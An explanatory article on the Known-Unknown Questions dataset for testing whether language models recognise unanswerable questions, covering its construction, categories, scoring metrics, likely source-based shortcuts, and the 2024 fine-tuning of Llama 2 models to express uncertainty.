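# The Known-Unknown Questions (KUQ) dataset: testing whether language models recognise questions that have no definite answer

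## What known-unknown questions are and how the dataset sorts them

The Known-Unknown Questions dataset (KUQ) tests whether large language models can tell questions that nobody can answer definitively from similar questions that have accepted answers. Alfonso Amayuelas and colleagues, most of them at the University of California, Santa Barbara, introduced KUQ in *Knowledge of Knowledge* (2023). They rebuilt it for a second version in 2024, which has 6,884 questions.

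A language model can confidently answer a question that has no answer. It generates text by adding one likely word after another, and nothing in that process stops it from naming the winner of an election that has not taken place. Researchers call such output hallucination. Amayuelas and colleagues argue that a model needs some ability to assess its own uncertainty to hallucinate less.

The problem persists in models newer than those of 2023. Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, partly blame reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good outputs, because many reward schemes favour producing an answer even when the question has none. They add that in medicine or law a fluent but made-up answer can do more harm than "I don't know", because people are more likely to trust it and act on it.

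### Where the phrase comes from

Donald Rumsfeld, then US Secretary of Defense, made the phrase "known unknown" famous in February 2002, when he told reporters that there are known knowns, known unknowns and unknown unknowns. Amayuelas and colleagues take their four-part division of knowledge from him, with unknown knowns as the fourth part. The parts differ in whether someone has a piece of knowledge and whether they are aware of having or lacking it.

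The date of Abraham Lincoln's birth is a known known. An unknown known is something a person has learned but cannot recall until given the right prompt. Whether life exists on other planets is a known unknown, since people can state the question and know that they lack the answer. Unknown unknowns can be recognised only in hindsight. A surgeon in 1700, for example, did not know that blood groups existed, and so could not have wondered which one a patient had.

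The grid does not specify whose knowledge it describes. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Yin, Sun and colleagues, 2023), released six days after KUQ, applies it to the model's own knowledge. There, a known unknown is a case where the model admits ignorance, and an unknown unknown is what Yin and colleagues call "talking nonsense with a straight face". In KUQ, a known unknown is something that people in general do not know. A model could therefore do well on one kind of known unknown and badly on the other.

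### Three kinds of not knowing

A model may reply "I don't know" because nobody can answer the question, such as whether there is life elsewhere in the universe. The question may also have an answer that the model doesn't know, such as the name of a village's mayor in 1974, which anyone with access to the right archive could look up. Or the question may be too vague to answer as it stands.

*Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of research on what models do and do not know, gives a formal version of part of this. Let $Q_k$ be the set of question-and-answer pairs that express a piece of knowledge $k$, and let $P_\theta(a \mid q)$ be the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives answer $a$ to question $q$. The knowledge is "model-specific unknown" if such pairs exist but the model gives the right answer a probability below some threshold $\epsilon$ for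 every one of them:

$$P_\theta(a \mid q) < \epsilon \quad \text{for all } (q,a) \in Q_k.$$

It is "model-agnostic unknown" if $Q_k = \emptyset$, meaning that no human could write down a correct pair. The survey classifies KUQ as model-agnostic.

When a model lacks an answer that is known, a web search or further training can supply it. Neither will help if nobody knows the answer, so the model should then decline to give one. The survey criticises existing refusal methods for not separating these cases, which leads models to refuse questions that do have answers.

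Ambiguous questions fit the formal scheme badly. The survey treats them as model-agnostic unknowns too, but they usually have good answers once the asker clarifies what they meant, so $Q_k$ is not empty. *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions* (Cole, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) offers a better distinction for this case, between uncertainty about what a question means ("denotational") and uncertainty about the answer once the meaning is fixed ("epistemic"). One of its examples is "Where does the new fallout game take place?" The asker might mean any of several games in the Fallout series, but if they mean *Fallout 76*, the answer is Appalachia.

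In symbols, with $d$ standing for a possible meaning of the question,

$$P(a \mid q) = \sum_d P(a \mid d)\,P(d \mid q).$$

Suppose a question has two equally likely meanings with different answers, and the model is certain of the answer under each meaning. It then gives each answer a probability of 0.5. The model looks unsure even though it knows both answers, because the user hasn't said which meaning they intended.

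KUQ contains mostly questions that nobody can answer, plus some that are too vague. Its authors did not choose questions based on what a particular model doesn't know. Using a term from Cole and colleagues, they describe KUQ as addressing uncertainty in the question's meaning. That seems a poor description of most of the dataset, since the meaning of a question such as whether there is life on other planets is clear.

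A model's own ignorance can still affect its score. The known questions come from existing question-answering datasets, and a weak model will not know all the answers. If it honestly replies "I don't know" to one of these questions, and the scorer counts that reply as classifying the question as unknown, the model loses marks.

### Abstention and how to score it

Abstention is a response that withholds a definite answer, such as saying that the answer is unknown, pointing out a false premise, or asking the user to clarify. In the simplest scheme, which Cole and colleagues use, the system computes a confidence score for its best answer, gives that answer if the score is above a chosen threshold, and abstains otherwise.

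A system that always abstains never gives a wrong answer, but it is useless. Researchers therefore need measures that count both wrong answers and unnecessary abstentions. They usually use precision, recall and F1, which all require choosing a class of interest. For both KUQ and Yin and colleagues' dataset, that class is the questions without answers.

In a hypothetical set of 100 questions, 40 are unknown and 60 are known. A model flags 50 of the questions as unknown and is right about 30 of them.

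- Precision is the share of flagged questions that belong to the class: 30 / 50 = 0.60.
- Recall is the share of the class that the model flags: 30 / 40 = 0.75.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of the two: 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75) ≈ 0.67.

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so perfect recall cannot make up for very low precision. A model can still get a fairly high F1 without distinguishing between the questions at all. If it flags all 100, it has a precision of 0.40, a recall of 1 and an F1 of about 0.57, which makes 0.67 less impressive.

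The scores also depend on which class is the class of interest. If it is known questions, the same model behaviour gives a precision of 40 / 50 = 0.80, a recall of 40 / 60 ≈ 0.67 and an F1 of about 0.73.

Liang and colleagues report two rates instead of the combined score. The first is how often a model refuses unanswerable questions, which is the same as recall. The second is how often it wrongly says "I don't know" to answerable ones. In the example, these rates are 75% and 33%. The second rate is a clearer measure than F1 of the harm to an ordinary user.

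### The six categories

Amayuelas and colleagues sort the unknown questions by the reason why they lack a definite answer.

*Future unknown* questions ask about events that have not happened yet. "What will the fastest form of transportation be in 2050?", an item from Yin and colleagues' dataset, would belong in this category. Such questions become answerable over time, as this one will by 2051.

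An *unsolved problem* is a question that research has not settled, such as whether life exists beyond Earth. These labels can also become outdated, but at no set date, and the question's wording doesn't show when this has happened. A model needs up-to-date knowledge of the field to know whether a problem is still open.

*Controversial* questions have no definite answer partly because people hold different values. For example, people disagree about whether the death penalty is ever just, and more data would not make them all agree. The survey on knowledge boundaries identifies bias as a risk here, because a model trained on skewed data may favour one group's view. A good response can explain the arguments in detail without picking a side, so a bare "I don't know" would be a rather poor abstention.

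A question with a *false assumption* takes for granted something untrue. There is often a definite correct response, which is to point out that the premise is wrong. The model must not accept the premise and supply details. The category fits oddly in a set of "unknowns", since the relevant fact may be well known.

*Counterfactual* questions are about what would have happened if the past had gone differently, such as how long the First World War would have lasted if the United States had stayed out. Historians can argue for one answer over another, and some answers are much better than others, but none can be checked because the war can't be rerun.

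The last category is *ambiguous*, which the 2023 version called "underspecified". These questions leave out something that the answer depends on, as the Fallout question does. The category has no sharp boundary. Cole and colleagues tried to predict which questions in an existing dataset human raters had marked as ambiguous. Their best method was 58% accurate, barely better than the 53% it would have scored by always guessing "ambiguous". They suggest that all questions may be somewhat ambiguous. If that is right, the label depends as much on where the annotator drew the line as on the question itself.

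The categories also overlap. For example, the paper illustrates false assumptions with a question about Detroit and the Olympics. Detroit bid repeatedly for the Summer Games in the twentieth century but never hosted them, so the premise is false. But the question also concerns events that never took place, so it could reasonably be labelled a counterfactual too.

This hardly matters for the basic test of known against unknown, because the question counts as unknown either way. But when a model must name the category, one that answers "counterfactual" for the Detroit question gets no credit for a reasonable judgement. Some of the difference in scores between two categories may also come from where the annotators put the borderline cases.

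### What existed in May 2023

KUQ was not the first attempt to test models on questions without answers, but earlier collections were either tiny or about something else.

The closest task to KUQ in aim was "known unknowns" in BIG-Bench, a large collaborative benchmark for language models. It pairs unanswerable questions with answerable ones on the same subject, and the model chooses between a concrete answer and "Unknown". In examples reproduced by Yin and colleagues, "How often did Abraham Lincoln cut his toenails?" is paired with a question about when Lincoln was born, and a question about what Barack Obama ate for breakfast yesterday is paired with one about what he likes to eat for breakfast. Because of this pairing, a model cannot succeed just by noticing that questions about Lincoln tend to be unanswerable. But the dataset catalogue of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, lists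 only 46 questions in total, both answerable and unanswerable, so a few lucky guesses shift the score by several points.

The examples also include a kind of unknown that KUQ's categories do not cover neatly. The facts about Lincoln's habits are lost, while those about Obama's breakfast are private but known to at least one person.

*Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) introduced SQuAD 2.0, which added over 50,000 unanswerable questions to an existing reading-comprehension dataset, in which a system finds the answer to a question in a given passage. Crowdworkers wrote the new questions to look like the answerable ones, because systems could too easily spot automatically generated ones. "Unanswerable" here means that the given passage does not contain the answer. The answer may well be in the next paragraph of the same encyclopedia article, so a system can do well on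 SQuAD 2.0 without being able to tell what humanity does and does not know.

SelfAware, a dataset by Yin and colleagues, is much closer to KUQ. It has 1,032 unanswerable questions and 2,337 answerable ones. The answerable questions come from SQuAD, HotpotQA (whose questions require combining facts from two Wikipedia passages) and TriviaQA. A model that calls every question in this mixture unanswerable gets an F1 of about 0.47. Yin and colleagues tested 20 models, and all were much worse than people at recognising which questions have no answer.

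SelfAware sorts its unanswerable questions into five groups: no scientific consensus, imagination, completely subjective, too many variables, and philosophical. Some of these match KUQ's categories fairly well, but the labels are no tidier than KUQ's. In one "too many variables" question, John earns 6 dollars mowing lawns and 18 dollars weeding, then spends "3 or 5" dollars a week, and the task is to work out how long the money will last. In KUQ's terms this question is merely ambiguous, because the money lasts eight weeks at 3 dollars a week and just under five weeks at 5 dollars, and a sensible assistant would give both figures.

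*Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) raises a deeper objection to SelfAware, which is that telling its types of question apart is mainly reading comprehension and doesn't require a model to assess its own knowledge. Much of this also applies to KUQ. "Will" plus a distant year is enough to identify many questions about the future, and "what if" identifies many counterfactuals. The objection is weaker for false assumptions and unsolved problems. The wording of a question about Detroit's Olympics doesn't reveal that the city never hosted them, so a model has to know that fact to catch the error.

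## The first version, May 2023

*Knowledge of Knowledge* introduced KUQ with 12,726 questions, half unknown and half known. Of the 6,363 unknown questions, crowd workers wrote 3,439, GPT-4 wrote 2,695, and 229 came from the web.

### Building the two halves

The crowd workers read an explanation of known-unknown questions and received one of the six categories with some examples. Each then wrote a question and explained why its answer is unknown. GPT-4 received similar instructions in a prompt that named a category, gave three examples, set a topic and subtopic, and asked for a "SHORT" question. The prompt also required a particular word from a list of 17, such as "what", "why" or "will", and ruled out others. The web questions came from Wikipedia's list of unsolved problems and from a site that collects impossible questions.

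The authors removed near-duplicates with Sentence-BERT, a model that turns sentences into vectors so that software can compare their meanings. They chose the similarity cut-off, 0.925, by trial. Crowd workers then reviewed each question's suggested category. They could accept it, pick a better one, or mark the question as known, in which case the authors dropped the question.

The known questions came from ELI5, a dataset built from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", where people ask for simple explanations. Each unknown question was used as a query to search ELI5 with BM25, a standard algorithm that ranks texts by the words they share with a query and gives rarer words more weight. The best match not already used became the paired known question, so an unknown question about black holes would tend to get a known question on the same topic.

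ELI5 questions can reasonably be treated as answerable. The forum's rules require questions to seek an objective explanation of well-established facts, according to *Reusable Templates and Guides For Documenting Datasets and Models* (2021). In *ELI5*, Fan, Jernite and colleagues (2019) checked 500 question-and-answer pairs and found that 94.5% of the answers fully addressed the question.

But an answer can address a question by correcting it. In *CREPE*, Yu, Min and colleagues (2022) found that about 25% of questions from the same forum contain a false presupposition. For example, one person asked how power plants store current, which they don't do. KUQ treats questions with false assumptions as a category of unknown questions. If the same share held in KUQ's known half, about 1,590 of its 6,363 questions would be mislabelled by the dataset's own definitions. Yu and colleagues mention another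 team's estimate of 10%, which leaves out partly false presuppositions and would give about 640. BM25 does not pick questions at random, so the true number could be higher or lower. Crowd workers checked the unknown questions, but Amayuelas and colleagues describe no similar check of the known ones.

### The known-or-unknown test

The authors tested five models on a sample of 1,200 questions. GPT-4, GPT-3.5-turbo and the older text-davinci-003 came from OpenAI. The other two, Vicuna-13B and Alpaca-7B, were openly available models fine-tuned from Meta's LLaMA.

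Each model was tested in three ways. In the zero-shot test, it was asked whether the question was "known or unknown", with no examples. In the few-shot test, it was given eight labelled examples first. In the self-ask test, it answered the question and then judged whether the question was known, with its own answer visible. Always giving the same label would score 0.5.

| Model | Zero-shot accuracy | Few-shot accuracy | Self-ask accuracy |
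|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.711 | 0.641 | 0.629 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.738 | 0.701 | 0.602 |
| text-davinci-003 | 0.566 | 0.710 | 0.609 |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.592 | 0.721 | 0.547 |
| Alpaca-7B | 0.502 | 0.500 | 0.570 |

GPT-3.5-turbo's zero-shot lead over GPT-4 is about 32 questions and could be due to chance. Examples raised the scores of text-davinci-003 and Vicuna by 13 to 14 percentage points and lowered GPT-4's by 7. Self-ask hurt three models and helped the two with the lowest zero-shot scores. These results are more mixed than the paper's conclusion that examples hardly help and self-ask does harm.

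The wording of the prompt may have reduced accuracy somewhat. People don't normally call a question "known", and a model could interpret the phrase to mean that the question itself is familiar. The results may also be biased in GPT-4's favour, since it wrote 42% of the unknown questions in the full dataset.

### What the recall figures mean

The 2023 paper reports precision and recall without specifying whether they refer to unknown questions, the natural class of interest for KUQ, or to known questions.

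GPT-4's zero-shot precision was 0.819 and its recall 0.542. Suppose there are $N$ questions in each class. GPT-4 then correctly flagged $0.542N$ questions of the reported class. The number it flagged wrongly was

$$0.542N\left(\frac{1}{0.819}-1\right)\approx 0.120N.$$

It therefore got 88% of the other class right. The average of 0.542 and 0.880 is 0.711, which matches the accuracy in the paper, so the sample must have been half known and half unknown. By the same calculation, self-ask, with a precision of 0.578 and a recall of 0.954, got about 30% of the other class right.

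| GPT-4 | If the figures describe unknown questions | If they describe known questions |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | Recognises 54% of unknown, 88% of known | Recognises 88% of unknown, 54% of known |
| Self-ask | Recognises 95% of unknown, 30% of known | Recognises 30% of unknown, 95% of known |

On the left-hand reading, GPT-4 is overconfident before it writes an answer, failing to recognise nearly half of the unknown questions, and far too cautious afterwards. The right-hand reading reverses the order, with GPT-4 too cautious at first and overconfident afterwards.

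The second reading seems likelier. Amayuelas and colleagues suggest that self-ask lowers accuracy because always trying to answer makes the model overconfident. That explanation is consistent only with the right-hand column. It also makes sense that a model would call a question "known" when the prompt already contains an answer to it. All five models had a self-ask recall of at least 0.83. If this reading is correct, GPT-4's main zero-shot error was to label answerable questions "unknown", and it recognised most of the unknown ones.

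F1 also depends on which class it is computed for. In the paper, GPT-4's F1 rises from 0.652 zero-shot to 0.720 with self-ask, while F1 for the other class falls from about 0.75 to 0.45. Accuracy is the same whichever class is chosen, so it is the safest number to quote from this test.

### Why a small classifier got nearly everything right

The authors also trained a classifier based on BERT, a language model from 2018, on 80% of the dataset and tested it on the rest. It was nearly 100% accurate, while people scored 0.74 on the same kind of judgement. Even the large version of BERT has only 340 million parameters, compared with 175 billion for GPT-3.

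A trained classifier has an advantage because it sees thousands of labelled examples. The label also doesn't depend on who is answering, as *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* points out about SelfAware. A classifier can therefore learn it from the question alone.

But BERT probably learned to recognise where the questions came from, which is easier than learning which ones have answers. The two halves of KUQ came from different sources, so it could have succeeded this way. This is an inference, since the paper doesn't explain the result, but several facts support it.

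Questions from ELI5 and GPT-4 differ in style. Fan and colleagues report that 44.8% of ELI5 questions start with "why" and 27.1% with "how", whereas "why" was only one of the 17 words on the list for GPT-4's prompts. ELI5 questions also average 42.2 words, because many posts add a paragraph of detail, while GPT-4 was told to be brief. The difference in length would be smaller if KUQ included only the opening question of each post, since the opening questions that Yu and colleagues took from the forum average 16 words. BM25 does little to reduce these differences because it matches questions by vocabulary, and two questions about black holes can still be written quite differently.

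A score close to 100% is also suspiciously high because some ELI5 questions have false presuppositions, unless BM25 happened to select very few of them. If a quarter of the known half rests on false premises, a perfect judge of answerability would call those questions unknown and agree with KUQ's labels only 87.5% of the time. With the lower estimate of 10%, agreement would be 95%.

Later experiments on similar data found the same weakness. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026) tested four categories of the 2024 version, which no longer uses ELI5. A simple classifier reached an AUROC of 0.94 using only TF-IDF, which represents a text by its word counts and gives less weight to words that are common across texts. AUROC is the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen unknown question a higher score than a randomly chosen known one, so 0.5 is chance.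 Classifiers trained on either KUQ or SelfAware and tested on the other reached 0.89 to 0.91. Kamiński and colleagues attribute this to a shared design, in which the known questions come from existing datasets and the unknown ones are written separately.

In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, Wagner (2026) trained a word-count classifier on SelfAware and reached 0.87. The same method reached only 0.59 on CREPE, where the questions with and without false presuppositions all come from one source, ELI5. Part of that drop may be due to the type of question, since false presuppositions have no typical wording, whereas many questions about the future contain "will". Words might therefore still be a useful guide to some of KUQ's categories even if every question had the same author.

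Inside larger models, at least, the signal includes more than surface cues. Kamiński and colleagues trained probes, simple classifiers that take a model's internal activations as input, and removed the part of the activations that word statistics could predict. The probes still separated SelfAware's two classes with an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.92. The researchers say this reduces the influence of surface cues but can't eliminate it, and that a dataset with matched wording is needed.

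An easier check on BERT would have been to test it on questions from other sources, but *Knowledge of Knowledge* reports no such test. Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025) tested classifiers for other answerability datasets this way in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, and performance fell by an average of 30.2% on datasets the classifiers had not seen in training.

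### Naming the category, and the effect of explanations on people

In another test, models had to say which of the six categories an unknown question belonged to. With one example per category, GPT-4 was right 66.5% of the time, GPT-3.5-turbo 52.6%, and Alpaca 15.8%, about the rate expected from guessing. Eight examples barely changed GPT-4's accuracy (65.9%), and answering the question first lowered it to 58.9%. The models did best on controversial questions and on those about the future, whose wording often reveals their category.

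People were no better than GPT-4 at this, with an accuracy of 0.67. Reading a model's explanation barely changed their overall accuracy. Their accuracy was 0.83 when they found the explanation useful, but that doesn't show that the explanations helped, because people tended to find them useful when the model had chosen the right category.

The authors also studied how explanations affect people's judgement of whether a question is known. Participants judged questions in three conditions:

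- With the question alone, their accuracy was 0.74.
- With a rationale in which GPT-3.5-turbo argued for its own verdict, it was 0.705.
- With a rationale that GPT-3.5-turbo wrote after being told the true label, it was 0.87.

The paper describes the sample only as a random subset of the questions, so the drop of 3.5 points may be noise. The rise to 0.87 is much larger, but participants in that condition saw a rationale for the correct answer, so they could improve just by agreeing with it. The authors found that people followed the model's reasoning even when it was wrong. A fluent explanation therefore does little to protect a user who can't already tell whether a question has an answer.

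### Answer Uncertainty Disparity

A model may label a question correctly when asked to classify it and still give a confident answer in ordinary use. To test this, the authors had each model answer known and unknown questions and measured how much more uncertain the answers to the unknown ones sounded. They call their measure Answer Uncertainty Disparity (AUD):

$$\text{AUD}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\left[f_i(X_{\text{unknown}})-f_i(X_{\text{known}})\right].$$

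Here $X_{\text{unknown}}$ and $X_{\text{known}}$ are the two sets of answers, and each $f_i$ is one of $M=4$ features with a value between 0 and 1:

- *Subjectivity* is the average score from TextBlob, a text-analysis tool, for how much opinion or emotion the answers contain.
- *Sentence uncertainty* is the average score from a language model that rates how certain a passage sounds. Its developers built it for writing about science.
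- *Hedges* is the share of answers with at least one phrase from a list that the authors compiled, such as "There is no definitive answer".
- *Uncertainty aspect* is the share of answers that a classifier marks as uncertain about how probable something is, as in "A is possibly associated with B".

The result can range from −1 to 1, and the paper rescales it to between 0 and 1 by computing $(\text{AUD}+1)/2$. A rescaled score of 0.5 means that the two sets of answers sound equally uncertain on average.

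| Feature, for GPT-4 | Unknown | Known | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjectivity | 0.465 | 0.429 | 0.036 |
| Sentence uncertainty | 0.394 | 0.333 | 0.061 |
| Hedges | 0.106 | 0.022 | 0.084 |
| Uncertainty aspect | 0.686 | 0.378 | 0.308 |

The four differences average 0.122, which gives a score of $(0.122+1)/2=0.561$. The other models scored between 0.543 (Alpaca) and 0.579 (Vicuna), so all five were close to 0.5, the score for no difference.

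The formula partly explains these low scores. Even if GPT-4 had used a listed hedge in every answer to an unknown question and in none to a known one, its score would have been only 0.676 with the other three features unchanged. The score is also an average, and a single feature, the uncertainty aspect, accounts for 63% of GPT-4's disparity. Hedges are the easiest feature to interpret, and they appeared in 10.6% of GPT-4's answers to unknown questions, compared with 34.8% for GPT-3.5-turbo. Even that gap might partly reflect which model's usual phrases were on the list.

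AUD can detect a broad change in tone, but not whether an answer is right or its uncertainty is justified. "Nobody has solved this problem" is a good abstention, yet it is neither subjective nor tentative. AUD is least suited to questions with false assumptions. The best reply to the question about Detroit's Olympics is that the city never hosted them, but a model that says so flatly would score lower than one that accepts the premise and speculates. The questions themselves can also affect the score, since an answer about the nature of happiness will probably contain more opinion than one about how a fridge works, however confident the model is.

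When the prompt stated whether each question was known or unknown, GPT-4's score rose only from 0.561 to 0.586, and Vicuna scored highest, at 0.639. Either the models made little use of the information or AUD did not capture the change in their answers. The paper acknowledges that a learned metric might assess uncertainty more precisely.

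## The 2024 version and the fine-tuned Llama 2 models

Amayuelas and colleagues published the second version of *Knowledge of Knowledge* in August 2024, in the Findings of that year's meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). In the main experiment, they fine-tuned Llama 2, a family of open models from Meta, and measured whether the models became better at admitting, in an ordinary response, that nobody knows the answer.

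### A smaller dataset from new sources

The 2024 dataset has 3,437 unknown questions and 3,447 known ones, about half the size of the 2023 version. It leaves out the questions generated by GPT-4 and those taken from the web, so GPT-4 is no longer tested on questions it wrote. All the unknown questions now come from crowd workers. The 2023 version had 3,439 crowd-sourced questions, so the two versions probably share almost all of them.

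As in 2023, the workers wrote questions for a given category and explained why nobody can answer them. Requiring an explanation makes it harder to submit a question that is merely difficult. Three workers then voted on each question's category.

Yin and colleagues were stricter when they built SelfAware. They collected 2,858 candidate questions from sites such as Quora and HowStuffWorks, and three analysts, who could use search engines, judged each one independently. The team kept only the 1,032 questions that all three considered unanswerable, whereas a majority vote can keep a question even if one person objects.

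The 2024 version takes its known questions from SQuAD, TriviaQA and HotpotQA instead of ELI5. The authors matched them to the unknown questions with SimCSE, which, like Sentence-BERT, compares sentences by meaning. The 2023 version used BM25, which needs shared words. SimCSE can match "Is there life beyond Earth?" with a question about Martian microbes even if the two share no important words.

Unlike ELI5, these sources provide short reference answers, so researchers can check automatically whether a model got a known question right. Their questions should also contain fewer false presuppositions than ELI5's, since most were written around facts that someone had already looked up. However, each SQuAD question was written about a particular passage, and without that passage a question such as "How many people attended the ceremony?" has no clear answer.

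The known and unknown questions still come from different sources, so any model trained on the new version can use the shortcut that probably explains BERT's near-perfect score in 2023.

### Scoring answers by their phrases

The 2024 version replaces Answer Uncertainty Disparity with a simpler measure that gives a verdict on each answer. It works as follows:

1. The model answers the question in its own words.
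2. Software searches the answer for any of 16 set phrases, such as "The answer is unknown", "There is much debate" and "It is difficult to predict". If it finds one, the answer counts as uncertain.
3. If it finds none, SimCSE compares the answer with each phrase. The answer still counts as uncertain if any similarity score is above a threshold.
4. An uncertain answer to an unknown question is a correct detection. An uncertain answer to a known question is a false alarm, and a definite answer to an unknown question is a miss.

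If $t$ is the answer, $u_1,\dots,u_{16}$ are the phrases and $T$ is the threshold, the answer passes the third step when

$$\max_i f_{\text{sim}}(t,u_i) > T.$$

The phrases and the threshold of 0.75 come from Yin and colleagues. They ran GPT-3 and InstructGPT models on 100 SelfAware questions and picked out 16 sentences that expressed uncertainty. To choose the threshold, they marked the uncertain sentences in 100 new answers from text-davinci-002 by hand and compared the method's results at several thresholds with their marks. At 0.75 the method found 85% of the uncertain sentences and flagged no others. At 0.70 it found 90%, but only 89% of the sentences it flagged were uncertain.

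Amayuelas and colleagues compared the method with human judgement and reported agreement of 0.90 and 0.96. If these figures are the shares of verdicts that matched, people would disagree with 4 to 10 of the method's verdicts in every 100. That level of agreement is enough to detect a large change in a model's behaviour, provided the errors are equally common before and after the change.

Scoring replies by their similarity to a list of phrases may favour the fine-tuned models. Yin and colleagues warn that phrases from GPT-3 and InstructGPT may miss the ways other models express uncertainty, and Llama 2 is one of those other models. Fine-tuning on KUQ teaches it to use phrases like those on the list. Suppose an untuned model replies to a question about the next financial crisis with "Economists have a poor record of forecasting these things, and I wouldn't trust any date". This is a sensible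 abstention, but it might not be similar enough to any of the phrases to count. A fine-tuned model that replies "The answer is unknown" scores a point even if it understands the question no better.

Like Answer Uncertainty Disparity, this measure can penalise a good reply that corrects a false premise or asks for clarification. For example, the 2023 paper gives "What is the exact weight of a watermelon?" as an underspecified question, and a model could reasonably reply by asking which watermelon. The phrase list is better suited to questions about the future and unsolved problems, but it can also credit an answer that begins "It is difficult to predict" and then makes a confident prediction. Later researchers replaced phrase matching with a language model that judges the whole answer.

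### Fine-tuning Llama 2

The authors fine-tuned the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 with LoRA (low-rank adaptation). This technique leaves the original weights alone and trains a small correction to them. For a weight matrix $W$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, the new matrix is

$$W' = W + BA,$$

where $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns, and $r$ is small. Training changes only $A$ and $B$. With a matrix of 5,120 by 5,120 and $r=8$, for example, it adjusts 81,920 numbers instead of 26.2 million.

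They tested the models on 1,377 questions, a fifth of the dataset. The table shows F1 for the two chat models, which Meta had already trained to follow instructions and hold conversations. It also shows the score a model would get by expressing uncertainty every time, assuming that half the test questions are unknown, as in the full dataset.

| Model | KUQ, before | KUQ, after | SelfAware, before | SelfAware, after |
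|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B-Chat | 0.545 | 0.788 | 0.469 | 0.739 |
| Llama 2 7B-Chat | 0.742 | 0.742 | 0.659 | 0.615 |
| Always uncertain | about 0.67 | about 0.67 | 0.469 | 0.469 |

GPT-4, without fine-tuning, scored 0.762 on the KUQ test. The fine-tuned 13B-Chat beat this much stronger model by only 0.026, and chance could explain part of a gap that small. The comparison also favours Llama, which had trained on thousands of questions from the same dataset.

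The abstract describes a considerable increase in F1 for the fine-tuned models, which is true of 13B-Chat but not of 7B-Chat, which gained nothing. Much of 13B-Chat's gain comes from its very low starting score, well below what a model would get by always expressing uncertainty. After fine-tuning, it scored only 0.046 higher than 7B-Chat had before fine-tuning.

It is odd that the larger model started so far behind, since Yin and colleagues found that F1 on SelfAware rose with model size in the GPT-3 and InstructGPT families. A 13-billion-parameter model is unlikely to be much worse than the 7-billion-parameter one at recognising which questions have answers. More probably, the untuned 13B-Chat hedged less often, or hedged in words that the scoring missed. In either case, training could raise its score a lot without teaching it anything new about the limits of human knowledge.

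The 2024 paper also reports the equal error rate (EER), which depends less on a model's general willingness to hedge. To find it, researchers move the threshold until the share of known questions that they wrongly flag equals the share of unknown questions that they miss. If this shared error rate is $e$ and each class has $N$ questions, there are $(1-e)N$ correct detections, $eN$ false alarms and $eN$ misses. At that threshold,

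$$F_1=\frac{2(1-e)N}{2(1-e)N+eN+eN}=1-e.$$

An F1 of 0.788 at this point would mean an EER of 0.212. A model whose answers carry no information about the question has an EER of 0.5, and so an F1 of 0.5 at the same point. It could raise its F1 to 0.67 by always sounding uncertain, but that would not improve its EER.

Fine-tuning achieved most of its benefit with about 256 to 512 training questions, less than a tenth of those available. This suggests that the models learned when to apply knowledge they already had, or simply learned to give a certain kind of reply to questions of a certain style. A few hundred questions are too few to teach a model which scientific problems remain open or which cities have hosted the Olympics.

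Prompting can have a similar effect. In an appendix, Amayuelas and colleagues say that instructions help models that have not been fine-tuned. Yin and colleagues also found that instructions and examples raised scores on SelfAware. The original GPT-3 davinci model improved by 28% when its prompt contained six worked examples. But their instruction gave "The answer is unknown" as an appropriate reply to an unanswerable question, and all three of their unanswerable examples ended with those words. That sentence is also the first of the 16 phrases used for scoring, so any gain from the prompt comes partly from giving the model the exact wording that is scored.

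### Transfer to SelfAware

Testing on SelfAware checks whether the models learned something more general than the style of KUQ. 13B-Chat gained 0.270, more than it gained on KUQ, but 7B-Chat lost 0.044, so the results are weak support for a general skill.

The larger model's starting score of 0.469 on SelfAware matches, to three decimal places, the score a model would get by calling every question unanswerable. This is probably a coincidence, since the same model scored too low on KUQ to have been calling every question unanswerable. But it means the gain starts from a score that a model could get without being able to tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

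SelfAware is also not fully independent of KUQ. Its answerable questions come from the same three datasets as KUQ's known ones: 1,487 from SQuAD, 668 from TriviaQA and 182 from HotpotQA. Yin and colleagues also used SimCSE to choose the answerable questions closest in meaning to the unanswerable ones. Because the two datasets contain many unanswerable questions on similar subjects, their searches may have picked some of the same answerable questions. A model that has learned to give definite answers to SQuAD-style questions will do the same on SelfAware without any wider understanding. Kamiński and colleagues later transferred simple classifiers successfully between the two datasets, which is consistent with this.

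The unanswerable questions are a better test because Yin and colleagues collected them from websites rather than commissioning them from crowd workers. Separate recall and false-alarm rates would show whether the 13B model improved on these questions or mainly became better at recognising trivia, but F1 combines the two rates.

Two volunteers judged 100 SelfAware questions and averaged an F1 of 0.849, but this score is not directly comparable with 13B-Chat's 0.739. The volunteers' recalls of 78.26% and 76.81% correspond to 54 and 53 out of 69, so 69 of the 100 questions must have been unanswerable, more than twice the proportion in the full dataset. Calling every question in this sample unanswerable would have scored 0.817.

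### Fewer correct answers to known questions

Fine-tuning also made the models worse at answering questions that do have answers. Amayuelas and colleagues call this loss slight, but 13B-Chat's accuracy on known questions fell by a third, from 0.33 to 0.22.

The main score, F1, depends only on whether an answer sounds uncertain, not on whether it is correct. A model that names Sydney as the capital of Australia scores the same as one that names Canberra. 13B-Chat could therefore gain 0.243 in F1 on KUQ while giving fewer correct answers. The fine-tuned model might be a worse assistant than the original for someone who mostly asks ordinary factual questions.

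How much worse the fine-tuned models are depends on what they gave in place of correct answers. "I don't know" is less harmful than a confident error, and it may also have replaced many wrong answers. The accuracy figures alone don't distinguish between these cases.

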